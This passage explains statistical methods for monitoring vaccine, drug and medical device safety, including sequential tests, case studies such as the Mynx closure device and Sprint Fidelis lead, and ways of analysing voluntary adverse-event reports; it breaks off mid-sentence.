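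The test for the whole population also signaled for these conditions once it had more data. By August 2021 there had been 138 cases in the 21-day risk window, and the rate ratio was 1.72. Reports of myocarditis after vaccination had already appeared in May. The test was slow partly because it pooled everyone over 21 days, which diluted a risk concentrated in a few groups. In the week after a second Pfizer-BioNTech dose, the Datalink confirmed 146 cases per million doses among boys aged 12 to 17, compared with 7 per million among women aged 30 to 39. A separate test for young males would probably have been faster, but investigators would have needed a reason to choose that group.

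In late 2022 the weekly tests signaled for ischemic stroke in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer-BioNTech's bivalent booster, which targeted both the original virus and the Omicron variant. In an ischemic stroke, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the CDC and FDA announced the signal in January 2023, before the investigation was complete. The ratio stayed above the threshold for eight weeks and then fell below it.

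Strokes clustered on days 13 to 22 after the booster. The cluster was hard to interpret because it ran to the end of the risk window and into the comparison window. The table gives the Datalink's other checks in people aged 65 and over, from Klein's March 2023 presentation.

| Comparison | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–21 after the booster with days 22–42 | 1.27 | 0.99 to 1.63 |
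| Boosted people with unboosted people | 1.07 | 0.89 to 1.28 |
| Days 1–21 with days 22–42, high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day | 1.65 | 1.02 to 2.72 |
| Days 1–21 with days 22–42, no flu vaccine on the same day | 1.19 | 0.87 to 1.62 |

The result for people who had both vaccines on the same day raised the possibility that the combination was responsible for the increase in strokes. The Datalink found no increase after flu vaccine alone. Heart attacks, which share many causes with strokes, showed no similar trend.

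Xu and colleagues examined 4,933 strokes among members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, comparing stroke rates across different periods in the same people. The rate in the 21 days after the Pfizer-BioNTech booster was 0.90 times the rate at other times (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.12). Among people aged 65 and over who had a flu vaccine on the same day, the ratio over 42 days was 0.75, which does not support the earlier suspicion. This health plan also supplies data to the Datalink, so the study is not fully independent evidence, but studies in England and Israel also found no increase in stroke.

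In one less reassuring new result, strokes were 2.13 times as common in the first 42 days among people under 65 who had both vaccines on the same day (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.46). Chart review confirmed 24 of the 37 strokes, and the ratio rose to 2.34, with a wider interval of 0.97 to 5.65. The increase was no longer statistically significant, but only because there were fewer cases. The result was also one of 27 overlapping estimates for the same vaccine and risk window, so at least one such result could easily occur by chance. A study of Medicare recipients linked same-day vaccination to strokes on days 22 to 42 and, for Moderna's booster, to brief, stroke-like attacks, but neither association matches the original signal. Overall, the evidence suggests that the signal was mostly or entirely a false alarm, though it can't exclude a small risk in some group.

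Announcing a signal early lets doctors and outside researchers look for the same problem, but the public then hears about many signals that later disappear. Klein says the team often had to present preliminary results at short notice, using comparisons that were hard to explain.

Korea had no sequential monitoring system when its COVID-19 vaccinations began. The replay by Jeong and colleagues shows when one might have signaled. For myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, the first signal came on September 30, 2021, five and a half months before the Korean public health agency recognized a causal link. For protein-based vaccines the lead was six months, although those signals were based on just two cases for each dose. These figures overstate the time monitoring would have saved, because the agency would still have had to investigate the signals before recognizing a link. The researchers also already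 knew that myocarditis was a risk when they chose to study it. The signals for anaphylaxis gave no useful warning, because the agency had accepted it as a possible reaction from the start.

The Korean tests produced no signals for heart attacks in any combination of age group, vaccine type and dose. FDA monitoring in the United States produced a signal for heart attacks in people aged 65 and over. Jeong and colleagues note that the American signal disappeared when analysts adjusted for time trends and for rates during the pandemic.

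### RSV vaccination in pregnancy

Pregnant women can receive Pfizer's RSV vaccine, RSVpreF, to protect their babies after birth. In a trial, preterm births were slightly more frequent in the vaccine group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Regulators responded by limiting the vaccine to certain weeks of pregnancy, and follow-up studies looked for an effect on preterm birth.

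*Sequential Safety Surveillance of RSVpreF Vaccination During Pregnancy Early in the Postapproval Period*, by Ashley Michnick and colleagues, appeared in JAMA Network Open on April 21, 2026 (Science Media Centre, 2026). It covered 13,619 vaccinated pregnancies. The comparison groups were women who had received other vaccines, women who had not received the RSV vaccine, and a historical group (AONL, *Study links maternal RSV vaccine to increased risk of hypertensive disorders*).

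Michnick and colleagues found no link with preterm birth, but disorders involving high blood pressure were 14% more common than in a concurrent comparison group and 29% more common than in a historical one. Early breaking of the waters was also more common. The excess in blood pressure disorders was about twice as large in the historical comparison, so at least part of the apparent effect probably comes from the choice of comparison group. The researchers warn that they could do little to control for confounding so soon after approval.

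Other studies have not settled the question. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reported interim results from another study led by Michnick, which matched women on earlier blood pressure disorders and other characteristics. It found no statistically significant increase in these disorders or in early breaking of the waters. Final results are due in 2029. *Rethinking Evidence Generation for Vaccine Safety in Pregnancy* describes a separate Datalink study that found an association with blood pressure disorders but no excess of preterm births or stillbirths. Ordinary confounding could explain an increase as small as 14%. But these disorders are common in pregnancy, so if the vaccine causes an increase of that size, it would affect many women.

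### Speed and missed harms

Frequent testing does little to shorten the investigation that follows a signal. Monthly testing of Shingrix began in June 2018, and the second test produced a signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome. More than two years later, the Datalink still had too few confirmed cases to determine whether the risk was real. Testing weekly instead of monthly would have saved a few weeks at most. A quicker answer required data on more vaccinated people, which Medicare provided.

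The record of past signals is much less informative about missed harms than about false alarms. Yih and colleagues could count false alarms because investigators followed up every signal. Counting missed harms would require equally thorough studies of outcomes that never produced a signal, and programs have little reason to do them.

Monitoring is likely to miss small increases in risk. In the Shingrix study, the historical rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome was about 7.5 coded cases per million doses, so three extra cases per million would be a relative risk of about 1.4. Reaching an upper limit of 20 expected cases would take 2.7 million doses, four times as many as the Datalink monitored. Even then, MaxSPRT would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the increase.

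Monitoring can also miss large risks. The Datalink's primary test did not signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Janssen vaccine, because the p-value was 0.08 and the threshold was 0.0048. Extending the risk window to 42 days raised the estimated rate ratio from 6.0 to 8.6 but lowered the p-value only to 0.03. Without the other comparisons and the voluntary reports, the published result would have been no signal.

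## Monitoring medical devices

Most suspected harms of a vaccine appear within weeks, but an implanted device has to keep working for years, so investigators can't stop counting adverse events after a short risk window. If a wire in the heart tends to fracture in its third year, investigators can't measure that risk from the 50,000 wires that surgeons implanted in the past two years.

Results also depend on how much experience doctors have with the device. Suppose doctors have a 2% complication rate during their first 50 uses of a new device and 1% afterwards, the same as with the old one. In the first year, most uses are among a doctor's first 50, so the new device appears to roughly double the risk. The excess then shrinks as doctors gain experience. The early complications are real, but training doctors may be a better remedy than recalling the device.

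Manufacturers also keep revising their products. If a new version triples the risk and accounts for a fifth of all uses, the overall complication rate rises by only 40%. Testing each version separately avoids this dilution, but each test covers fewer patients and requires records that identify the version. A US insurance claim usually shows that a patient received a defibrillator, but not which model. In an October 2026 editorial in The BMJ, Koji Todaka of Kyushu University Hospital proposed standardized device identification and clear links to registries, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*.

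### Adjusting for differences between patients

Doctors choose a device to suit the patient, so one device may have more complications because sicker patients receive it. The risk-adjusted SPRT, proposed by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, accounts for this by assigning each patient an expected risk. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (Matheny, Normand and colleagues, 2011) tested the method on deaths after heart bypass surgery.

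A regression model first estimates each patient's probability of dying, p, from age, illnesses and other risk factors. The test then compares the hypothesis that the model is right with the alternative that the odds of dying (the chance of death divided by the chance of survival) are r times as high. After each operation the score changes by

ln r − ln(1 − p + rp) if the patient dies, and −ln(1 − p + rp) if the patient survives.

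With r = 2, the death of a patient who had a 1% risk adds 0.68 to the score, and the death of a patient who had a 20% risk adds 0.51. Survival subtracts 0.01 for the low-risk patient and 0.18 for the high-risk one. The score of a hospital that accepts very sick patients therefore doesn't drift toward an alarm unless more of them die than the model predicts. The boundaries are the same as in Wald's ordinary test.

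Matheny and colleagues ran the test retrospectively on 23,020 bypass operations performed in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2007, refitting the model each month and restarting each hospital's score each year. In its annual reviews, the state had found excess mortality in 5 of 83 hospital-years (a hospital-year is one hospital in one year). The test signaled in all five and raised one false alarm. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because four of the five hospital-years came from the same hospital. The first public notice about that hospital had come at least two years after the operations.

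Restarting the score made the test comparable with the annual reviews but probably reduced its power. At a 2% death rate, the test needs about 320 operations on average to reach a decision for a hospital with doubled odds of death, and the hospitals averaged about 290 a year.

Another method, propensity score matching, models the choice of device instead of the outcome. A propensity score is a patient's estimated chance of receiving the device, given the characteristics on record. Suppose a 75-year-old woman with diabetes had a 30% chance of receiving device A, and did receive it. The analyst pairs her with a patient who had nearly the same chance but received device B. Among patients with the same score, those who received A should have, on average, the same mix of ages and illnesses as those who received B. The analyst can therefore balance many characteristics by matching on a single number,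 but only those in the records.

### DELTA and the Mynx closure device

Michael Matheny and the cardiologist Frederic Resnic built DELTA (Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis), the best-known automated system for monitoring devices. The open-source software can run several kinds of test, including the risk-adjusted SPRT, and emails users when it finds a possible problem, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance study* (2017).

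Its main study monitored the Mynx, a device that seals the hole a catheter leaves in the groin artery. Earlier studies had already raised suspicions about it. The data came from CathPCI, the US registry of procedures to open narrowed heart arteries. Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, describe the procedure:

1. Investigators write a protocol that names the device, the comparison devices, the outcomes and the patients to exclude.
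2. Every quarter, registry staff remove patients' identities and upload the new records.
3. DELTA matches each Mynx patient so far with one who received another closure device within six months. The propensity score uses 15 variables, and the two patients' scores may differ by at most one percentage point.
4. DELTA calculates the complication rate in each group and a confidence interval for the difference.
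5. It widens the interval to allow for repeated looks, using an adapted version of O'Brien and Fleming's method from clinical trials.
6. If the widened interval excludes zero, DELTA sends an alert.

*Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 73,124 patients treated with the Mynx device between January 2011 and September 2013.

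| Outcome before leaving hospital | Mynx | Other closure devices | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78) |
| Bleeding at the puncture that needed treatment | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.62) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13 to 1.34) |

The difference in vascular complications was about 4 per 1,000 patients, or roughly 300 extra complications among those studied. The relative risks were higher in women, people with diabetes and people aged 70 or over. All the alerts recurred in a separate sample of 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

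The first alert for vascular complications came after nine months of data. O'Brien and Fleming's method probably delayed it. If doctors used the Mynx at a steady rate and the risks were constant, the z-score for the difference would have averaged 2.6 after one quarter, 3.7 after two and 4.5 after three. For 11 quarterly looks, the standard O'Brien–Fleming thresholds at those points are 6.9, 4.9 and 4.0, so an alert in the third quarter is what one would expect. Pocock's flat threshold of 2.58 would probably have produced one by the second quarter. Each quarter of delay meant about 30 extra complications in the registry. (The results appeared in print in 2017, more than five years after the end of those nine months, so the choice of threshold was a small part of the total delay.)

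Majithia and colleagues then tested how much earlier an alert could have come by adding 36,693 Mynx patients treated from July 2009 onward and repeating the analysis. The alert came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than before, but it took 15 months of data instead of nine. It may have needed more data partly because 17 looks were planned instead of 11, which raises the threshold at the third look from 4.0 to about 5.0 under O'Brien and Fleming's method.

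The study estimates that recalling the Mynx at the time of the alert could have avoided between 952 and 1,035 vascular complications. That looks too high. About 79,000 patients received a Mynx after the alert, and at a complication rate of 1.2%, about 950 of them would have had a complication, so the estimate seems to include every complication. Most of those patients would presumably have received another closure device, with a complication rate of 0.73%, so a recall would have avoided about 370 complications.

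To check for false alarms, the same group monitored five catheters that remove clots from heart arteries and that they expected to be equally safe. In *Comparative Safety of Aspiration Thrombectomy Catheters*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues (2019) report no alerts for death or major heart complications among 95,925 patients over 33 months. Among the most commonly used catheters, the relative risks of death ranged from 0.96 to 1.03. This is some evidence that the matching worked, but five devices are too few to measure a false alarm rate.

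### When one hospital causes the alert

None of the 15 variables in the Mynx propensity score describes the hospital or the doctor. Suppose one hospital has a 3% complication rate with every device and every other hospital has a 1% rate. If half of a device's uses and a tenth of its competitors' uses are at the first hospital, the overall complication rates are 2% for the device and 1.2% for its competitors. The device then appears to raise the risk by two-thirds, though it is as safe as its competitors at every hospital.

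In an earlier DELTA study, *The Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis Network Study*, Kumar, Matheny and colleagues (2015) monitored 23,805 artery-opening procedures at five Massachusetts hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Two of their 24 analyses produced alerts, both for the Perclose closure device. In matched patients, minor vascular complications were 4.14 times as common with Perclose as with other closure devices, and vascular complications overall were 2.06 times as common.

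The excess came mainly from one hospital, and other methods of risk adjustment gave the same pattern. A general defect in the device should have raised the rate at all five hospitals. The staff's technique with Perclose is a more likely explanation, although that hospital may also have recorded minor complications more thoroughly. The two alerts were not independent, because the count of all complications includes the minor ones. If each of the 24 analyses had a 5% chance of a false alert, one or two would be unsurprising.

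Matching patients within the same hospital would remove general differences between hospitals. It would also exclude hospitals that use only one device, and it can't correct for staff who are less skilled with one device than with another. Investigators have to examine each hospital's results separately to account for that difference in skill. In the Mynx study, a single poorly performing hospital could hardly have caused the alert, since the extended data came from 1,479 centers. But hospitals that preferred the Mynx might still have differed from the rest.

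### Replaying the Sprint Fidelis failures

Closure devices cause most of their known complications within hours or days. The Sprint Fidelis, a lead (wire) that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, could fracture long after surgery. Its manufacturer, Medtronic, withdrew it in October 2007, after 268,000 had been implanted worldwide.

*Early Detection of an Underperforming Implantable Cardiovascular Device* (Hauser, Mugglin et al., 2012) used DELTA to analyze old records from three medical centers month by month, comparing the Fidelis with Medtronic's Quattro Secure, a lead that had performed well. Over the whole study, 84 of 1,035 Fidelis leads failed (8.1%), compared with 23 of 1,675 Quattro leads (1.4%).

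Comparing those percentages each month would have been misleading, because the Fidelis leads were newer and had had less time to fail. The researchers instead used the log-rank test, which compares leads of the same age. For each failure, the test calculates the share of Fidelis leads among all leads that had lasted at least as long as the failed one. If the two types are equally reliable, that share is the chance that the failed lead is a Fidelis.

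The first alert came in October 2005, 13 months after the first Fidelis implant and two years before the withdrawal, and the alert continued in every later month. But Cardiovascular Business' *Automated safety surveillance tools may help spot faulty devices sooner* reports that the first alert was based on one failure among 419 Fidelis leads.

A single failure can look far more significant than it is. Suppose a lead fails at an age that only 50 Fidelis leads and 850 Quattro leads have reached. If both types are equally reliable, the chance that the failed lead is a Fidelis is 50/900, or 5.6%. But if it is a Fidelis, the usual normal approximation for the log-rank test gives a z-score of 4.1 and a p-value below 0.0001. Hauser and colleagues also set the alert at p < 0.05 for every monthly look. Twenty equally spaced looks at that level give a false alarm rate of about 25%, as calculated earlier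 for clinical trials.

After matching patients on propensity scores, the researchers got their first alert in July 2006, 15 months before the withdrawal. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Use of an automated safety surveillance tool could have identified Fidelis lead* reports that the alert disappeared after January 2007 and returned in June. A gain of about a year seems more realistic than two, and even that assumes somebody would have acted on an intermittent alert. Hauser and colleagues describe such an alert as "hypothesis-generating", a reason for further studies. They chose this lead because they already knew it was faulty.

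### A CUSUM for time to failure

A time-to-event CUSUM also allows for the age of each device, and it can detect a risk that changes after years of monitoring. It uses the hazard, which is the failure rate at a given age among devices that have lasted that long. If leads normally fail at a rate of 0.2% a year when new and 2% a year in their third year, investigators following 1,000 leads of each age should expect about 22 failures in a year. They recalculate this count as the leads age and use it in the ordinary CUSUM, which resets at zero.

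Registries often record that a patient died but not why. Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner (2026), in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, developed a version for this problem in cancer registries. They treat each patient's hazard of death as the sum of two parts: the population hazard h_P, which comes from national life tables, and the excess hazard h_E due to the disease. The chart looks for a change in the excess alone. If the alternative is that the excess is ρ times as high, each death adds

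ln[(h_P + ρh_E)/(h_P + h_E)]

to the score, and each patient's follow-up subtracts (ρ − 1) times the excess deaths expected from it.

Suppose the excess hazard is 10% a year and ρ is 1.2. The death of a 50-year-old with a population hazard of 0.2% adds 0.18. The death of a 90-year-old with a population hazard of 20% adds only 0.06, because old age is more likely to be the cause. The same calculation could be used to monitor deaths among people with artificial heart valves.

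This version has no simple formula for the alarm threshold, so Tran and colleagues find it by simulating many registries in which nothing changes. The table shows how often their charts detected a real increase before monitoring ended, with thresholds set for a 5% chance of a false signal.

| New patients per year | Length of monitoring | Increase in excess hazard | Affects everyone from the start | Affects everyone from halfway | Affects only new patients from halfway |
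|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 years | 10% | 60% | 38% | 21% |
| 250 | 10 years | 20% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| 3,700 | 5 years | 5% | 58% | 37% | 10% |
| 3,700 | 5 years | 10% | 99% | 93% | 42% |

The last column is most relevant when a new model of a device is faulty, because patients with the old model are unaffected. Their normal results dilute the excess of adverse events, and patients with the new model have had less time to come to harm. If the registry records the model, a separate chart for each one would remove the dilution.

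The method also depends on a good estimate of the normal hazard. Tran and colleagues ran five-year simulations designed to have a 5% false alarm rate. The actual rate averaged 5.7% when they estimated the hazard with the right type of curve, but 10.2% when they fitted a smooth curve to a hazard that changed in steps. When records arrive late, they suggest either counting a patient's time at risk only once the record has arrived or running the chart over each new batch afterwards, though both options delay the signal.

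### MaxSPRT and the pelvic mesh reports

Without a registry, investigators may have only the reports that manufacturers, doctors and patients send to a regulator. Some women treated with pelvic mesh for prolapse or incontinence developed severe chronic pain or mesh erosion. Australia's regulator received its first report about the mesh in 2006 and withdrew the devices used for prolapse in November 2017.

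*Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reports could have given an earlier warning. The Australian reports are free text without standard medical codes, so the study used software that groups related words into topics. A report counted as a pain report if at least about 5% of its text belonged to the pain topic. This identified all 70 pelvic mesh reports that clinicians had classed as pain reports, and 7 of the 32 that they had not.

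Each quarter, the researchers compared the share of pelvic mesh reports that mentioned pain with the share for hernia and other mesh. They used MaxSPRT and two methods common in drug safety. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second, and the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN) compares the observed number of reports with the expected number. The researchers adjusted the PRR and BCPNN thresholds to account for repeated testing.

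All three methods could have produced a signal as early as the third quarter of 2014, three years before the withdrawal. The evidence was much stronger by the end of 2014, when 26 of the 45 pelvic mesh reports received so far (58%) mentioned pain, compared with 15 of 58 (26%) for the other meshes. Of the 19 pelvic mesh reports that arrived in the last quarter, 17 mentioned pain. Such a sudden change may mean that patients had begun to hear about the problem and report it, not that the mesh had become more dangerous.

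The researchers then simulated the effect of errors in the software's classification. They also randomly assigned the mesh reports to two invented brands, so that any signal would be false.

| Method | Signal before the last quarter of 2014 | Signal after that quarter | False signals between invented brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSPRT | 21% | 17% | under 0.5% |
| PRR | 29% | under 2% | 4.9% |
| BCPNN | 42% | under 2% | 3.3% |

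MaxSPRT was the slowest method and had the fewest false signals. Its false signal rate was far below the permitted 5%, so its threshold was probably too strict for these data, and a lower one might have reduced the delay. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MaxSPRT is inherently slower. It also used only 102 pelvic mesh reports from more than five years, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a larger database.

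### Bundled and late reports

The reports may be wrong. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's device database, according to the professional society RAPS. The FDA normally gives them 30 days to report an event, or 5 working days for certain high-risk events. It has sometimes allowed them to bundle many events into one summary report. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that, under an earlier exemption program, the FDA received more than 480,000 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone that it did not publish.

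The FDA ended that program in 2019 but continued to allow summary reports through exemptions that it never made public, according to Kenner's article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026). The article covers a study in The BMJ by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues, who examined every summary report in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), they found 6,308 reports covering 159,503 adverse events, 91% of which involved devices in the highest risk class, and the number of reports filed each year rose from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024.

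An analyst who counts each summary report as one event would miss most events, since the average report covers 25. The database has a field for the number of events, but manufacturers wrongly entered "1" in 423 reports, which hid 11,902 events, or about 28 per report. No sequential test can correct for this, because a device with 28 hidden injuries could look as safe as its competitors, and lowering the threshold would mainly add false alarms about other devices.

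The reports also often lack the detail investigators need to choose an outcome. In 57% of them, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use.

Late filing delays signals and can bias comparisons between devices. Zhou and colleagues found that 55% of the summary reports missed the 30-day deadline. An earlier BMJ study covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers filed 71% of these on time and 9.1% after more than 180 days, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. A test that compares recent counts would make those devices look safer than competitors whose makers report promptly.

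BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) notes that an editorial accompanying that study argued that Congress should support active surveillance using data from routine care. The American College of Cardiology's *Cardiovascular Device Safety Can't End at Implantation* (2026) reports that a national device network launched in 2016 had begun active surveillance of only two devices when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed it in 2024. The network planned to reach 14 by 2027. The College, which runs CathPCI, argues that registries would need to follow devices over their full lifespan. CathPCI records outcomes only until the patient leaves the hospital. That was long enough to detect bleeding after the Mynx, but a registry with the same limit would have missed nearly all the Fidelis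 failures.

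## Testing voluntary reports when the number exposed is unknown

Device reports would leave out the patients whose devices worked even if every manufacturer filed complete reports on time, and voluntary reports about vaccines and drugs have the same gap. But reports come from everywhere a product is used, including places with no registry or linked health records, and they are often the first evidence of a rare harm. Statisticians have several ways to test these reports without a full count of the people exposed, each relying on an assumption about how people report.

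### Why a count of reports is ambiguous

The number of reports of an adverse event is roughly

reports = people exposed × risk of the event × share of events reported,

plus duplicates and mistaken diagnoses. Suppose 100,000 people use a product, 1 in 1,000 has the event, and a tenth of those people report it. The regulator receives 10 reports. It would receive 20 if the product had twice as many users, if the risk were twice as high, or if a news story doubled the share of people who report.

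*Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on veterinary drug reports, uses two human painkillers to illustrate the problem. In 2024 there were 727 reports for paracetamol and 10 for meloxicam. Far more people take paracetamol, so it is unlikely to be 73 times as dangerous.

Even when the number of doses is known, the share of reactions that people report may not be. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had dose counts by age for Pandemrix, the main swine flu vaccine of 2009–2010. According to MHRA's *Swine flu vaccines and antiviral medicines* (2011), it received 1.50 reports per 1,000 doses for people aged 15 to 44 and 0.14 for people aged 65 and over. The vaccine may have caused stronger reactions in younger people. The agency also suggested that younger people had better access to the online reporting form, and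 that a sore arm or a fever disrupted their days more. It could not tell from the reports which explanation was right.

### Comparing one product's mix of reports with another's

Disproportionality analysis avoids the missing number of users by asking what share of a product's reports mention a given event. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Seizures | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 40 | 960 |
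| Other vaccines | 100 | 9,900 |

Seizures make up 40 of the 1,000 reports for vaccine A (4%) and 100 of the 10,000 reports for other vaccines (1%). The proportional reporting ratio, which Kelly and colleagues applied to pelvic mesh, is 4%/1% = 4. The reporting odds ratio is similar, at (40 × 9,900)/(960 × 100) = 4.1. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* applies a common rule, which is to flag a product when the proportional reporting ratio is above 2 and there are at least three cases.

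If vaccine A had ten times as many users, or if its users were twice as likely to report every kind of event, both numbers in its row would grow by the same factor and the ratio would still be 4. But a change that affects only some events alters the ratio. If news about seizures brought in another 40 seizure reports, the ratio would rise to 7.7. If instead the vaccine caused sore arms that led to another 1,000 reports, the ratio would fall to 2.0 and the vaccine would no longer be flagged, although its seizure risk had not changed. The ratio would also miss a product that doubled the risk of every event, because its mix of reports would look normal.

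Small counts also make the ratio of received to expected reports unreliable. *Signal detection on spontaneous reports of adverse events following immunisation* describes a database at the vaccine maker GSK that held 147,015 reports in 2010, covering 28,425 pairs of a vaccine and an event, or about five reports per pair on average. If 0.5 reports are expected and 3 are received, the ratio is 6, but a couple of chance reports could account for it.

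GSK's analysts used an empirical Bayes method, which uses the whole database to estimate how much ratios of reported to expected counts usually vary, then pulls the unreliable ones toward the average. In a simplified version with a gamma prior of shape 1 and rate 1, 3 reports against 0.5 expected give a raw ratio of 6 but an adjusted ratio of (1 + 3)/(1 + 0.5) = 2.7. With 300 reports against 50 expected, the raw ratio is still 6, but the adjusted ratio is 5.9. The adjustment makes small counts less misleading, but it doesn't set a limit on false alarms when analysts repeat the calculation as reports arrive.

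### MaxSPRT with an assumed reporting rate

The MHRA ran MaxSPRT every week on reports about the swine flu vaccines. It based the expected counts on ten years of general practice records, then adjusted them for under-reporting.

The result can depend heavily on the share of cases assumed to be reported. Suppose a program expects 10 cases among the people vaccinated so far and has received 8 reports. If people report every case, there is no excess. If they report half, the expected number of reports is 5 and the MaxSPRT score is 0.76. If they report a quarter, the expected number is 2.5 and the score is 3.81, which would be a signal because it exceeds the Bell's palsy network's critical value of 3.63.

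Mistaken reports, by contrast, make the risk look higher than it is. The MHRA received 14 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after Pandemrix or an unspecified swine flu vaccine. At the normal rate of about 1 case per 100,000 people a year, about 7 cases would occur by chance in the 42 days after 6.2 million doses. If all 14 people fell ill within that time, the reports alone would suggest at least a doubled risk. But when the agency followed up each report, only two met any level of the standard case definition, and it found no confirmed evidence of an increased risk.

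The review covered reports up to June 2010 and found no new risks from either swine flu vaccine. Later studies linked Pandemrix to narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder that doctors often diagnose many months after it begins. Weekly tests of reports can't detect such a harm until doctors have diagnosed cases and the cases have been reported.

A negative result is more convincing if it holds for every plausible reporting rate. British girls began receiving Cervarix, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, in 2008, and the MHRA anticipated reports of chronic fatigue syndrome, which also occurs in unvaccinated girls of that age. The government's *Human papillomavirus immunisation programme* estimated that 100 or more cases would occur by chance among vaccinated girls. *Bivalent human papillomavirus vaccine and the risk of fatigue syndromes in girls* (2013) found that the number of reports was consistent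 with the normal rate even if few cases were reported. A follow-up study compared different periods in 187 girls with fatigue syndromes and estimated a relative risk of 1.07 in the year after vaccination (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 2.00). This agrees with the reports but doesn't rule out a fairly large increase in risk.

The MHRA knew how many people had been vaccinated, but dose counts are sometimes missing or arrive too late. Samiullah and colleagues adapted MaxSPRT for this situation, using voluntary reports in the Australian state of Victoria. They suggest taking the event's normal rate from reports in earlier years, or from records of how often people seek treatment for it. They replace the number of people vaccinated with an estimate of exposure time based on the interval between vaccination and reaction. They also adjust for reporting delays, using past delays if the vaccine and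 event are familiar and current reports if they are new.

If exposure is estimated from the reports themselves, a vaccine with many users looks the same as one that prompts many reports. Samiullah and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on artificial data that they altered to make the test signal. Their example therefore shows how to do the calculation, but not how often the test would detect a real harm or raise a false alarm.

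### Comparing groups of users of the same product

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares groups of people who use the same product or system, such as a vaccine, a lender or an AI system. Its test needs each group's share of the users but not the total number of users. If young men are 10% of the users and 30% of the people reporting harm, they may be harmed more often, or they may be more likely to report harm when it happens.

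Let p be a group's share of the users and q its long-run share of the reports. Investigators choose a factor β and test whether q is greater than βp. With β = 2, they test whether the group's share of the reports is more than twice its share of the users.

To draw a conclusion about harm, investigators also need an assumption about reporting. Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of people actually harmed. The ratio counts false reports too, so a group can have a high ratio because its injured members report more often or because its uninjured members do. The group's share of the reports then depends on two things:

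q/p = (the group's report-to-incidence ratio / the average ratio) × (the group's rate of harm / the average rate of harm).

The last factor is the group's relative risk, meaning its risk compared with the average user's, not with that of people who never used the product. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk is at least (q/p)/b. A group that the test flags therefore has a relative risk of at least β/b, unless the signal is a false alarm.

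In Dai and colleagues' example, a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users, and no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than b = 1.25 times the average. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same reports would be consistent with no extra harm. Investigators can't determine b from the reports, so they have to estimate it from other data or defend a guess.

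Dai and colleagues also derive a limit on the rate of harm itself. Let f be how often unharmed members of the group report, and h how often harmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. If h is greater than f, a flagged group's rate of harm is at least

(β − f)/(h − f).

With β = 1.5, f = 1 and h = 2, at least half of the group must have been harmed. Dai and colleagues call these assumptions generous, but they would be far from realistic for a rare injury. If 1 in 100,000 users is harmed and only harmed people report, they report 100,000 times as often as the average user. The formula then gives a minimum rate of 1.5 per 100,000, only 1.5 times the average.

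The method compares users with other users, so it can't detect a harm that affects every group equally. A vaccine that tripled everyone's risk of stroke would leave each group's share of stroke reports unchanged.

### The sequential Z-test and the betting test

Dai and colleagues test each group again whenever a report arrives. Their sequential Z-test counts the reports from the group and signals when, after t reports in total, the count exceeds

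tβp + C√(2.07 t ln[K(2 + log₂ t)²/α]),

where K is the number of groups and α is the total type I error. The first term is the average count if the group's share were exactly βp. The second is an allowance for chance, which grows slightly faster than √t, as a test with no end date requires.

The test has two versions. The strict version sets C to 1/2, the largest possible standard deviation for a yes-or-no outcome, and its type I error guarantee holds for any number of reports. The approximate version uses √(βp(1 − βp)), which is smaller for most groups, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports. Dai and colleagues therefore required a minimum number of reports before the approximate version could signal.

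Suppose a group makes up 10% of the users, β is 2, and investigators test 29 groups with a total type I error of 10%. After 100 reports, the strict test signals if at least 43 are from the group, and the approximate test signals if at least 39 are. After 1,000 reports, the strict test's threshold is 275, or 27.5% of reports, which is much closer than 43% to the 20% that the null hypothesis allows.

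The betting test is anytime-valid, like the bets on Bell's palsy described earlier, but here the gambler bets on which group the next report will come from. If the gambler stakes a fraction λ, between 0 and 1, each report multiplies the money by

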